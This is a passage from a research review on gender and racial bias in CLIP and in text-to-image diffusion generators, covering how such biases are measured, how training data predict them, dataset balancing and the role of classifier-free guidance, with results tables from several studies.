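They also calculated an effect size for each group against everyone else. The crime word most strongly associated with Middle Eastern people was "terrorist" (1.05), compared with "felon" for Black people (0.37) and "psychopath" for White people (0.32). Every group must have a top-ranked word, so the smaller effects are weak evidence of a particular stereotype. The association with "terrorist" is much stronger and fits the high rate of crime words in LAION captions for Middle Eastern people.

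One of the four versions, DebiasCLIP, had received extra training to reduce gender bias. It had the least gender bias but the most racial bias, so Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that correcting one bias can worsen another. However, their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra training, because DebiasCLIP divides pictures into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and the original OpenAI model they compared it with uses patches of 32 × 32. The two models may have differed in bias before the extra training.

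### Zero-shot labelling

In a zero-shot labelling test, CLIP chooses the label closest to an image from a list. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues ran this test on 10,000 FairFace portraits, with a list that included animal and crime-related labels. CLIP gave the animal labels most often to Black people and the crime-related labels more often to men than to women. Adding the label "child" greatly reduced the harmful labels for young people, so results of this kind depend on the labels offered as well as on the model.

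Wolfe and Caliskan also used a labelling test to find that CLIP matches White, male and middle-aged people most readily with the word "person" alone. In a related 2022 experiment with blends of two faces, CLIP labelled 89.1% of the images halfway between an Asian and a White woman as Asian. This resembles the old social rule of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the minority group. It also fits the idea that CLIP treats White as the default and changes the label at any visible departure from it.

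### How well the data predict gender bias

Hamidieh and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-400M for the source of CLIP's occupational stereotypes. Among captions with a gendered pronoun, 69% of those mentioning a nurse had a female pronoun, compared with 26% of those mentioning a CEO. This difference is in the same direction as CLIP's associations, but the researchers checked only seven words, chosen because CLIP's associations with them were stereotyped.

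Girrbach and colleagues made a much larger comparison, using their gender labels for the whole dataset. They combined a long list of social roles and occupations, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", with words from So-B-IT, which gave 3,710 words. About 2,600 of these appeared in at least 100 captions. For each of these words, they took the pictures that showed only women or only men and calculated the share that showed women. They then calculated the association effect in CLIP, using three sets of test pictures.

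They repeated the comparison with two early versions of Stable Diffusion, 1.1 and 1.4. For each word, they generated images until they had 100 showing exactly one person of recognisable gender, or had made 500 attempts. They measured the generator's bias as women's share of these images.

To see how closely the two kinds of bias agree, they fitted a straight line that predicts a word's bias in the model from its bias in the data. The usual measure of fit is

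$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the model's bias for word *i*, $\hat{y}_i$ is the line's prediction, and $\bar{y}$ is the average over all words. An R² of 1 means that every word lies on the line, and 0 means that the line predicts no better than the average does.

For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, R² was between 0.57 and 0.71. It was highest when the test pictures also came from LAION-400M, and the pattern was similar across 12 CLIP models. For the two versions of Stable Diffusion, R² was 0.64 and 0.63. Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results by saying that 60% to 70% of gender bias is linearly predictable from the data. The fit was poorer for the So-B-IT words, probably because many are adjectives that often describe things other than people.

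An R² of 0.64 corresponds to a correlation of 0.8. Predictions for single words are still rough, with a typical error 60% as large as the error from guessing the average every time. R² also measures how well the data predict differences between words, not the total amount of bias, so it would stay the same if training shifted every word equally far toward men. Something like this shift does occur. Words that appear about equally often with women and men tend to be closer to men in CLIP, and many words that appear mostly with women still produce mostly men in Stable Diffusion.

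A high R² does not prove that the co-occurrences caused the bias. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, yet LAION-400M predicts its bias about as well as it predicts CLIP's. Web datasets are similar enough that co-occurrences in one can predict the bias of a model trained on another. The labels are also a problem, because the SigLIP classifier that produced them may use some of the same visual shortcuts as CLIP.

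The unexplained part may have several sources. Replacing the straight line with a curve raised R² by only one to three points. Girrbach and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that associations also spread between words. "Captain", for instance, might move closer to men partly because it often appears with "ship", and "ship" with men. Some of the remainder is noise, since a share calculated from 100 pictures has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

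The line fitted poorly for crime words. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to the small sample of 59 words. Another likely reason is that nearly all of these words lean toward men in both the data and the model, which leaves little variation to predict. The data could still have caused the overall association between men and crime, even though the correlation within this group of words is weak.

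The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who are not White. If a group makes up 2% of the people pictured with a certain word, a sample of 100 pictures would contain about two people from that group, and one more would raise its share by half. Predicting racial bias in this way would require a dataset with more pictures of the smaller groups.

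### Larger datasets and different sources

If CLIP learns its associations from the mix of people in the data, more data with the same mix should not remove them. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP models trained on LAION-400M with models of the same design trained on LAION-2B. The test pictures were standardised portraits of 597 people who had stated their own race and gender, all with a neutral expression and the same grey T-shirt. The models had to choose from eight labels: "human being", four animal labels, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table shows how often they chose "criminal" for men.

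| Model | Training data | Black | Latino | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (smaller) | LAION-400M | 89% | 84% | 63% | 42% |
| | LAION-2B | 49% | 38% | 27% | 10% |
| ViT-B/32 (smaller) | LAION-400M | 99% | 98% | 89% | 89% |
| | LAION-2B | 80% | 51% | 33% | 10% |
| ViT-L/14 (larger) | LAION-400M | 12% | 2% | 8% | 0% |
| | LAION-2B | 77% | 71% | 61% | 29% |

With more data, the smaller models used "criminal" less and the larger one used it much more. Birhane and colleagues emphasise the larger model's rises of 65 percentage points for Black men and 69 for Latino men. But the same model's use of "suspicious person" fell by 65 points for Black men and 75 for Latino men, and its use of the correct label, "human being", rose slightly for both groups. With the larger dataset, the model mostly replaced one insulting label with another, so counting only "criminal" makes it look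 much worse than before. The correct label fell most for White women, by 56 points.

The ranking of the groups varies less between models than the totals do. All six models labelled Black men "criminal" more often than other men, and Black women more often than other women. Birhane and colleagues warn that different labels or a different prompt could reverse the effect of dataset size. Other training settings, such as batch size and the number of passes through the data, may also have affected the results.

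Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, tried to separate the effects of model size, dataset size and data source. They used FairFace and PATA, a set of pictures that show people in scenes such as offices and laboratories. Their measure, skew, is the relative difference between two groups' rates. If a model gives a crime label to 3% of men and 1% of women, the skew is 2, because men's rate is 200% higher. For race, they averaged the skew over all pairs of groups. These are the results for crime labels:

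| Model | Training data | Gender, FairFace | Gender, PATA | Race, FairFace | Race, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 3.59 |
| Smaller | LAION-400M | 0.45 | 1.86 | 1.64 | 0.69 |
| Smaller | LAION-2B | 1.07 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
| Larger | OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 0.23 | 0.20 | 5.28 | 1.54 |
| Larger | LAION-400M | 2.18 | 3.10 | 2.76 | 2.18 |
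| Larger | LAION-2B | 2.65 | 1.24 | 4.02 | 4.64 |

Replacing OpenAI's data with LAION-400M increased gender skew in three of four comparisons and reduced racial skew in three of four. The paper's abstract reports the opposite, but the table is more reliable. Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B increased skew in six of eight comparisons. The effect of model size depended on the data. Larger models had less gender skew when trained on OpenAI's data, but more racial skew when trained on LAION's.

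These figures are uncertain. The larger LAION-trained models gave crime labels to only about 3% of FairFace portraits, so a few errors can produce a large ratio. There is also only one model for each combination, so there is no way to separate the effect of the data from chance differences between training runs.

The same study tested models before and after a correction, which gives a cleaner check on whether correcting one bias worsens another. The method removes directions that represent gender and race from the text embeddings. In the smaller OpenAI model, it reduced gender skew for crime labels on FairFace from 1.19 to 0.11, but racial skew rose from 1.81 to 2.95. On PATA, both fell. In the larger OpenAI model on FairFace, racial skew fell and gender skew rose. The correction can therefore reduce one skew while increasing the other, but its effect on each is hard to predict.

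In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) tested 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They used a version of the association test with one set of pleasant attributes and one set of unpleasant attributes. For each picture or word representing a group, they subtracted its average similarity to the unpleasant set from its average similarity to the pleasant set, and compared the results between groups. The choice of dataset predicted the effect sizes. Model size, model design and dataset size had no significant influence.

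Models trained on CC12M had some of the smallest effects, and Ghate and colleagues used them as the baseline. Effects were 0.33 higher for LAION and 0.61 higher for DFN, a dataset selected by a neural network trained to recognise good image-text pairs. Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering data for accuracy amplifies social bias. They suggest that CC12M's effects were small because its makers had replaced people's names in the captions with the word "person".

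The evidence on filtering is weaker than it seems because the overall figures include tests that aren't about people. Two of the five kinds of test compare flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons. Effects on these two correlated strongly with accuracy, so a more accurate model can score as more "biased" without treating people any differently. For gender, Ghate and colleagues counted a link between women and pleasantness as the human-like direction, and the significant correlations with accuracy were negative. Separate estimates for the social groups would show whether filtering strengthens associations about people.

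### Training on balanced data

Comparing existing models can't establish cause, because their datasets differ in many ways. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed the data deliberately. They trained over 150 models on WebLI, a Google dataset of web images, using either the original image-text pairs or a balanced selection. Most of the models processed a billion pairs during training.

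Their program inferred gender and occupation from both the image and the caption. It then gave each pair a weight *q* between 0 and 1, the probability of keeping it, so that two conditions held approximately:

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)]\right| \le \epsilon_R, \qquad \left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)\,y]\right| \le \epsilon_D$$

Here *s* is 1 if the pair shows, say, a woman and 0 otherwise, π is the target share of women, and *y* is 1 if the pair involves a given occupation. The first condition brings women's overall share close to the target, and the second does the same within each occupation. The two ε values set the allowed deviation. The program looks for weights that meet these conditions while changing the data as little as possible. It removed about 10% of the pairs.

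Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured two biases, a general preference for "man" or "woman" on ImageNet pictures, few of which show people, and an association between gender and occupations. Balancing the data reduced both biases, but training on more of the original data did not reduce either.

The two biases behaved differently when the data changed during training. The general preference depended heavily on the data used last. When a model trained on balanced data for the first 90% of the time and on the original data for the final 10%, much of the preference returned. Conversely, a short final phase on balanced data effectively reduced it. Associations with occupations changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether it came first or last, so a short final phase can't undo them.

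Some associations may also persist through related concepts. A model could link pilots with men because cockpits look like machines, and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. To prevent this, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also removed the link between gender and related concepts such as "computer" and "briefcase". This further reduced the general preference but worsened the associations with occupations, probably because the program could no longer satisfy all its conditions at once.

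In a further experiment, they trained SigLIP on 10 billion examples, with the related concepts included in the balancing. They then gave the model random pairs of pictures, one of a man and one of a woman, and tested which person it matched to a given occupation. For the most biased occupation, the gap between how often it chose each gender fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on FairFace, which means it chose the favoured gender about 65% of the time instead of 69%. On the two other picture sets, the gap fell from 38.2 to 33.7 points and from 28.4 to 20.5.

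This is better evidence that co-occurrences cause the associations than the correlation in LAION-400M, because the researchers changed the co-occurrences and the associations weakened. Yet roughly 70% to 90% of the largest gap remained. Errors in the gender and occupation labels or concepts missing from the list could account for some of this. The result suggests that direct co-occurrences are only part of what a model learns from, as Girrbach and colleagues also suspect.

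In the main experiments, balancing the data improved image classification on average but made the models worse at matching pictures with captions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues traced both effects to the removal of pictures of people. Most classification tests contain few people, whereas over 40% of the pictures in COCO, a common test of caption matching, show them. In the SigLIP experiment, which also filtered out poorly matched image-text pairs, accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5% on ImageNet and from 86.0% to 87.1% on COCO caption matching. The balanced models could still tell women from men, so their lower bias did not come from an inability to recognize gender.

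### From embeddings to images and scores

A generator that uses CLIP's text encoder receives the prompt only as an embedding, so it can inherit the associations in it. *Bias Begets Bias* gives a mathematical condition under which it must. Let *b* be a prompt such as "nurse" and *a + b* the same prompt with a gender added, such as "woman nurse". Then

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_b, p_{a+b}) \le L\sqrt{T}\,\lVert e(b) - e(a+b) \rVert$$

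The left side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two prompts give to any set of images. The right side depends on the distance between the two embeddings, the length *T* of the denoising process, and *L*, a limit on how much the network's output can change when the embedding changes. If the right side is 0.1 and "woman nurse" always produces a woman, then "nurse" must produce a woman at least 90% of the time.

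According to the paper, this guarantee would apply only if the embeddings were extremely close. In practice, the gender bias of CLIP's text embeddings across 146 professions was only mildly correlated with the gender of the people Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated. The generator's training data were also imbalanced, so even this correlation doesn't isolate the effect of the embeddings.

To separate the effect of biased text embeddings from that of unbalanced training pictures, the researchers trained a small generator from scratch on 36,000 artificial pictures, with equal numbers of men and women among the nurses, philosophers and other people. They used older word embeddings, trained on news text, in which "nurse" is closer to "woman" and "philosopher" is closer to "man". After they discarded unclear images, women made up 59.6% of 109 nurses, 44.6% of 130 philosophers and 50.4% of 139 unspecified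 people. The shortage of women among the philosophers could be chance, but the 15-point difference between nurses and philosophers probably isn't. The experiment shows that biased text embeddings can skew images even when the training pictures are balanced, but it didn't measure how large the effect is for CLIP and a full-sized generator.

In a 2022 study summarised by Girrbach and colleagues, Wolfe and Caliskan found that CLIP associates being American with being White. When they asked an image generator guided by CLIP to turn portraits into "an American person", it lightened the skin of people from every racial group they tested. A question-answering model that used CLIP as its image encoder identified 97% of White people as American, but only 3% of Asian people.

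Biased embeddings also distort the scores researchers use to judge how well an image fits its prompt. CLIP, for example, scores images of female doctors lower than images of male doctors. *Bias Begets Bias* proposes comparing each image with both "male doctor" and "female doctor" and keeping the higher score. This kept the average score roughly constant whatever the mix of men and women, which suggests that the bias came largely from CLIP's embedding of the word "doctor" on its own. The method works only for attributes specified in advance, and it can still favour one group if CLIP matches "male doctor" with men more closely than "female doctor" with women.

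## Whether image generators exaggerate the imbalance in their data

An image generator learns to imitate its training pictures, so one would expect it to show women and men in roughly the proportions found in the data. Researchers call it bias amplification when the output is more skewed than comparable training data. A generator could amplify bias and still fit the pattern in the previous section, where the data predicted 60% to 70% of gender bias. Detecting amplification requires comparing the shares of women and men in the output with those in the training data, one occupation at a time.

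### Measuring amplification

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, found that models that label pictures amplified the gender imbalance in their training data. They trained one model to name the activity in a picture and the person doing it. Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training pictures, but only 16% in the model's labels for new pictures. Across 212 activities, the share of the gender that was more common in training was on average 5 percentage points higher in the model's labels. For activities where that gender's share in training was already above 70%, the average increase was 7.2 points.

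Suppose a third of the cooks in the training data are men. When a cook is half hidden and could be either a man or a woman, a labelling model will be right most often if it always answers "woman", so it can exaggerate the imbalance by labelling every unclear case that way. An image generator doesn't have to choose a single best answer, because it draws a new picture each time. If it has learned the proportions correctly, a third of the cooks it draws will be men.

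Seshadri and colleagues adapted the comparison to generators. For an occupation *o*, they define amplification as

$$A_o = |G_o - 50| - |T_o - 50|$$

Here $G_o$ is the percentage of women among the generated images and $T_o$ is the percentage among the training pictures. A positive result means the output is further from an even split than the training data. For the engineers discussed earlier (10% women in the output, 25% in the training pictures), amplification is 40 − 25, or 15 points. It is zero if we count only training pictures whose captions have no gender words.

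The formula doesn't account for the direction of the bias. If women fell from 60% of the training pictures to 30% of the output, it would give 10 points of amplification, even though the bias had reversed. Seshadri and colleagues therefore leave out occupations whose majority changes. This makes the average easier to interpret, but excludes some of the shifts toward men described in the previous section.

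### How much the captions explain

The study covered 62 occupations and four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a/an [occupation]" and "A portrait photo of a/an [occupation]". For each occupation, Seshadri and colleagues randomly sampled 500 LAION captions that mention it. They kept only pictures, real or generated, that showed a single face whose gender CLIP assigned with at least 90% probability. On average, Stable Diffusion 1.4 seemed to amplify bias by 12.57 points. The researchers then repeated the comparison with captions more like the prompts.

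| Training captions used | "Face" prompt | "Portrait" prompt | Average of four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that mention the occupation | 10.24 | 17.57 | 12.57 |
| Those without gender words | 6.49 | 13.58 | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 3.59 | 12.62 | 6.76 |
| Most similar, without gender words | 1.11 | 8.72 | 4.35 |

Gender words matter because, as with the engineers, caption writers use them more often when a person's gender is unexpected for the job. In the sample, 68% of captions for female mechanics specified gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics.

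Captions and prompts also differ in meaning. A LAION caption with the word "president" may refer to the head of a company or a basketball club, while Stable Diffusion usually draws a national leader when given that word. To find better matches, Seshadri and colleagues used a separate language model to select the 500 captions closest to each prompt. For "president", these included captions for official portraits of Ronald Reagan and Donald Trump.

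With both restrictions, amplification was statistically indistinguishable from zero for two of the four prompts but remained clear for the "portrait" and "at work" prompts. The wording of a prompt can also change which gender is in the majority. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

In a last test, Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions as prompts and generated ten images from each. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points, or 2.05 points for captions without gender words. This test leaves the generator little room to exaggerate the imbalance. When a caption specified gender, the generator followed it 98.4% of the time, and other details can also indicate gender, such as "muscular bearded" in a caption about an athlete. The researchers therefore call the result a lower bound.

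The study is strong evidence that not all of the gap comes from the model. Smith and colleagues cite the engineers as an example of amplification, but that gap disappears when the captions match the prompt. The average gap of 4.35 points that remains after both restrictions still needs another explanation.

### Generators without captions

Removing the captions is one way to test whether training itself changes the proportions. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on uncaptioned photographs of either celebrities' faces or clothes. They then generated 10,000 images from each model without a prompt. The same classifier labelled these images and a held-out set of real ones, so many of its errors should cancel out when the two sets are compared.

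For clear-cut attributes, such as gender, hats and glasses, the shares in the generated and real images differed by an average of 0.71 percentage points for faces and 0.98 for clothes. For attributes that come in degrees, such as smiling or looking young, the average differences were 3.25 and 4.73 points.

Part of the larger difference comes from the classifier, which turns a continuous score into a yes or no. Many faces lie near the boundary between smiling and not smiling, so a slight change in the generated expressions can change the labels of many of them. Few faces lie near the boundary for glasses. Zhang and colleagues sorted the attributes by how many images lie near the boundary. Gender counts as clear-cut here because the classifier was seldom unsure about it.

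These are absolute differences, so they don't show whether majorities grew. The two datasets are also much narrower than the web. Still, a diffusion model without captions or guidance can evidently reproduce the proportions in its data quite closely. A smaller diffusion model and a GAN, an older type of generator, had larger shifts. The GAN's images were of similar quality, so good image quality doesn't guarantee accurate proportions.

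### What guidance does to the proportions

Most diffusion models use guidance to make images sharper and closer to the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, describe the usual method. During training, the program replaces the caption with an empty one for a random fraction of the examples, so one network learns to estimate noise both with and without a caption. When generating an image, it makes both estimates at every step and exaggerates the difference:

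$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(\varnothing) + w\,[\epsilon(y) - \epsilon(\varnothing)]$$

Here *y* is the prompt, ∅ is the empty prompt and *w* is the guidance scale. At *w* = 1, the formula returns the ordinary estimate for the prompt, with no extra guidance. Ho and Salimans use *w* = 0 for no extra guidance, so their *w* = 2 is equivalent to *w* = 3 here. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses *w* = 7.5 by default.

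In an idealised model, guidance changes the probability of each image *x* to

$$p_w(x \mid y) \propto p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^w$$

The first factor is the probability of the image without a prompt, and the second is the probability that the image would have the caption *y*. At *w* = 1, Bayes' rule gives the ordinary probability of the image given the prompt. At higher values of *w*, the caption's fit to the image has more weight.

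Suppose that 57% of the people in images without a prompt are men, which is at the low end of what FairFace found in LAION-5B, and that men are 75% for some occupation without extra guidance. Suppose also that *p(y | x)* depends only on the person's gender. It is easiest to work with odds, the number of men per woman. They are 57/43, or 1.33, without a prompt and 75/25, or 3, with the prompt, so the prompt multiplies them by 2.26. At scale *w*, guidance applies this factor *w* times:

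$$\text{odds}_w = 1.33 \times 2.26^{\,w}$$

At *w* = 3, the calculation gives about 15 men per woman, or 94% men. At *w* = 7.5, it gives about 600 men per woman, or 99.8% men. The results for two other occupations are quite different.

| Men without extra guidance (*w* = 1) | *w* = 3 | *w* = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 94% | 99.8% |
| 57% | 57% | 57% |
| 50% | 36% | 14% |

In this model, guidance pushes an occupation's share of men away from the share in images generated without a prompt, which is 57% here. If an occupation has equal numbers of women and men, its share of men is below 57%, so the prompt is evidence for a woman. Guidance gives that evidence 7.5 times the weight, which reduces the share of men from 50% to 14%.

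### Why real generators behave differently

Real generators are much less extreme than this formula predicts. If 90% of the engineers generated without extra guidance were men, the formula would predict fewer than one woman in a million at the default guidance scale of 7.5. Seshadri and colleagues found about 10% women, presumably at or near that scale.

The assumption about *p(y | x)* is one reason. How well an image fits the word "engineer" also depends on details such as a helmet, drawings or a building site. Guidance can therefore improve the fit by adding a helmet to a picture of a woman, without changing her gender.

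The procedure also doesn't produce the distribution in the formula. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) showed this in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* for two common samplers, the programs that carry out the denoising steps. Guidance combines the two estimates separately at each noise level, and the resulting sequence of distributions isn't the one you would get by drawing images from the formula's distribution and gradually adding noise to them.

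Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, propose a different idealised model. Generators make much poorer images without a prompt than with one, so they model the images without a prompt as a single bell curve and those for a prompt as several separate clusters. In this model, guidance exaggerates the features of each cluster and concentrates the images around the one that the generator would make from zero noise. They derive a limit on this concentration. They found both effects in large image generators.

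Pfrommer and colleagues did not study gender, but their equations can be compared with the earlier example. With two well-separated clusters along a single line, a cluster with 75% of the images would grow to about 88% at a scale of 3 and 97% at 7.5, a weaker effect than in the simple formula. Two equal clusters would stay equal, because this model places the images without a prompt midway between them. The two models therefore make different predictions for a balanced occupation, which experiments can test.

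Not every generator computes guidance this way. According to *Strike a POSE* (2026), FLUX.1-dev is "guidance-distilled", meaning its developers trained it to imitate the guided result directly. It makes no separate estimate for an empty prompt, so researchers can't test how guidance affects its output by changing that prompt.

### Separating guidance bias from model bias

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, measured what guidance adds. They divide the total bias at scale *w* into two parts:

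$$\underbrace{Q^w - T}_{\text{total bias}} = \underbrace{(Q^w - Q^{\text{ref}})}_{\text{guidance bias}} + \underbrace{(Q^{\text{ref}} - T)}_{\text{model bias}}$$

$Q^w$ is a group's share of the output, $Q^{\text{ref}}$ is its share at a reference scale, and *T* is the target share. In the example above, the target is 50% and the reference scale is 1. The output at *w* = 3 is 94% men, so the total bias is 44 points, of which 25 are model bias and 19 are guidance bias.

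To observe guidance bias with known data, researchers coloured handwritten digits red or green. The share of red ranged from 20% for one digit to 80% for another, much as the share of women varies between occupations. Without extra guidance, the trained model's output was within about 2 percentage points of the training shares. The gap widened as the guidance scale rose, and about two-thirds of the change came between the two lowest scales. A study that starts at a fairly high scale can therefore miss most of the effect.

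Kim and colleagues also guided one diffusion model with each of two separate classifiers, one trained on the original digits and the other on digits with the colour shares reversed. The classifiers shifted the model's colours in opposite directions. This is good evidence that the direction of the change comes from the guidance, since nothing else in the generator differed.

#### A condition for fair guidance

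Guidance would leave the proportions alone if its scores had the same distribution in every group. Let *f(x)* be the score that guidance gives to an image, such as *p(y | x)*. Starting from the proportions before guidance, the ratio between groups *a* and *b* at scale *w* is

$$\frac{P_w(a)}{P_w(b)} = \frac{P_0(a)}{P_0(b)} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^w \mid a]}{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^w \mid b]}$$

Equal average scores don't ensure that groups keep their shares at every scale. Suppose two groups are equally common, every image of group *a* scores 0.5, and the images of group *b* score 0.2 or 0.8 equally often. Both averages are 0.5, so at *w* = 1 the groups stay equal. At *w* = 3, the average of *f* cubed is 0.125 for *a* and 0.26 for *b*, and *b* grows to about 68% of the images. At high scales, the group with the best-fitting images gains share, even if its typical image fits no better. If the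 whole distribution of scores is the same for both groups, the last fraction is 1 at every scale. The proof concerns the idealised distribution, and Kim and colleagues extend it to the actual sampling process only for a simplified Gaussian case.

When guidance uses a separate classifier, researchers can train that classifier to meet the condition approximately. Kim and colleagues did this for celebrity faces. Their new classifier reduced the variation in women's share across guidance scales from 20.6 to 3.5 percentage points for "smiling" and from 39.2 to 12.4 points for "blond hair".

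Ordinary text prompts involve no separate classifier, so the StayFair method changes the empty prompt instead. It moves the prompt's embedding toward "male" or "female" until the lowest and highest guidance scales give similar shares of men and women for the occupation. If an occupation has 75% men and so do the images for the adjusted empty prompt, the difference between the two noise estimates should no longer favour either gender.

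#### Results on three generators

Kim and colleagues tested 33 occupations at five guidance scales on each of three generators. They generated 100 images for each combination, repeated this three times, and used CLIP to label the gender. The table shows the largest bias at any scale, averaged over occupations, where bias is the distance of women's share from 50%.

| Generator | Scales | Ordinary guidance | StayFair |
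|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.5–12.5 | 32.5 | 30.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.5–7.5 | 43.0 | 36.6 |
| FLUX.2 | 1.0–5.0 | 44.3 | 36.0 |

On FLUX.2, women's share of an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 points across guidance scales with ordinary guidance and by 8.4 with StayFair. Scores for image quality and fit to the prompt hardly changed. Guidance is therefore a source of bias, but apparently not the main one, since a bias of 36 points still means a split of 86 to 14. The improvement on Stable Diffusion 1.5 may have been small because the tested scales started at 2.5, which left out the range where most of the change seems to happen.

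The study also helps decide between the two idealised models. Kim and colleagues plotted women's share at a high scale against their share at a low one. Raising the scale tended to increase women's share only in occupations that started above 61% women on Stable Diffusion 3, or 63% on FLUX.2. An occupation with 55% women at a low scale would tend to lose women as the scale rose. If guidance always favoured the majority, the turning point would be 50%. When the researchers shifted the empty prompt toward "male", the turning points moved to 52% and 50%. The simple formula predicts this shift because it uses images made without a prompt as the point of comparison. It gets the direction of the effect right, though not its size.

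The turning points suggest that both generators tend to generate women without a prompt, and that guidance then shifts the images for most occupations toward men. On FLUX.2, a higher guidance scale increased the share of the real-world majority gender in 96.2% of cases for mostly male occupations, but in 39.6% for mostly female ones. This may help explain why generators often show too many men even in mostly male occupations.

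Nobody outside the companies knows where the lean toward women comes from, because neither generator's training data are public. Kim and colleagues suspect that the developers rebalanced the data or the training objective. If so, trying to show more women overall may have reduced their number in some occupations. Tuning after pretraining could also have shifted the proportions. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose LAION data contain more men, the turning point was on the male side of 50%.

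Guidance does not always increase the share of the largest racial group either. With Stable Diffusion 3, it raised the share of the largest of four racial groups among authors but lowered it among singers and scientists. Among photographers, the shares of two groups rose. StayFair reduced the variation across guidance scales from 20.2 to 16.0 points, a smaller improvement than for gender on FLUX.2.

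Guidance can also undo earlier corrections. One version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 was given extra training to balance gender at a guidance scale of 7.5. Its balance drifted at other scales, and women's share varied by an average of 19.3 points. Repeating the extra training with randomly chosen scales reduced this variation to 12.0 points but raised the average bias from 14.1 to 16.5. A method called StayFair reduced the variation to 9.4 points and left the average bias about the same. Testing a generator at one scale therefore doesn't show that it is balanced at others.

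### Steps and added noise

Other settings can also determine whether a model reduces or amplifies a bias. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) kept the trained models fixed and varied how they generated images. Some of the models had been trained on handwritten digits, where each digit usually had its own background colour. With little guidance and few denoising steps, these models produced the usual colour less often than it appeared in the training data, but with strong guidance they produced it more often.

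When Stable Diffusion 2.1 was given the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", men's share of the images rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased from 6 to 250. Women's share fell from 5.1% to 1.3%, about a quarter of what it had been. The samples ranged from several thousand images at low step counts to 673 at 250 steps, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Mislabelling is harder to exclude. An LVLM judged whether each person was a man, and the same trend would appear if it mistook a few more men for women in the rougher images made with few steps. This explanation is less likely because image quality soon stopped improving while men's share kept rising, and because the digits, whose colours are easy to measure, showed a similar trend. Roos and colleagues did not estimate the share of men among lawyers in the training data, so the result shows that bias changes with the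 settings but not whether the generator amplifies it.

They suggest that using few steps causes numerical errors that push some images toward rarer outcomes. They also found that adding fresh random noise around the middle of generation increased the bias in the digits. Noise added very early or very late made almost no difference, probably because the middle steps decide the colour. The explanation is incomplete, because the number of steps mattered for the digits only when the sampler added noise, but mattered for the lawyers even without it.

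### Auditing across guidance scales

Since users can change the guidance scale, an auditor may want to know the worst result across a range of scales. In *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the computation this takes by training a small stand-in model. At each denoising step, they decoded the unfinished image and used CLIP to score how masculine the person looked, from 0 to 1. The stand-in learned to predict how this score develops at a given scale, so it could estimate the final score without generating an image.

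They audited Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without StayFair. They measured the largest distance between the average score and 0.5 at any scale, and allowed a distance of up to 0.10. They counted a violation if the whole 90% confidence interval was above this limit.

| Prompt | Ordinary guidance | StayFair |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.367–0.468, violation | 0.162–0.263, violation |
| Librarian | 0.405–0.506, violation | 0.338–0.439, violation |
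| Scientist | 0.068–0.168, inconclusive | 0.041–0.142, inconclusive |

StayFair roughly halved the gender gap for lawyers, who looked mostly male, and slightly reduced the gap for librarians, who looked mostly female. Kim and colleagues likewise found that changing the guidance in Stable Diffusion 1.5 leaves much of its bias in place.

The intervals account for sampling error but not for errors in the stand-in. Rahman and colleagues checked the stand-in against real output at eight scales not used to train it. In 18 of 24 combinations of prompt and scale, the difference was no larger than random variation could explain. The worst case was the scientist prompt at a scale of 20, where the two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.093, almost as much as the allowed distance. The results for lawyers and librarians are far enough from the limit that such errors would not change them, but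 a "pass" from the stand-in for a nearly balanced prompt would need to be confirmed with real output.

An estimate took 0.26 seconds, about 19 times faster than the 5.04 seconds needed to generate and score an image, but this comparison excludes preparation time. For each prompt, the researchers first generated 6,000 images to train and test the stand-in, and another 1,600 to check it at eight new scales. Generating 1,000 images at each of those scales would have given a direct answer with 8,000 images, only slightly more than the 7,600 they used. Because every new prompt needs its own training images, the method saves substantial time only when an auditor wants many more scales or samples for the same prompt.

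## How preference tuning and reward models add bias

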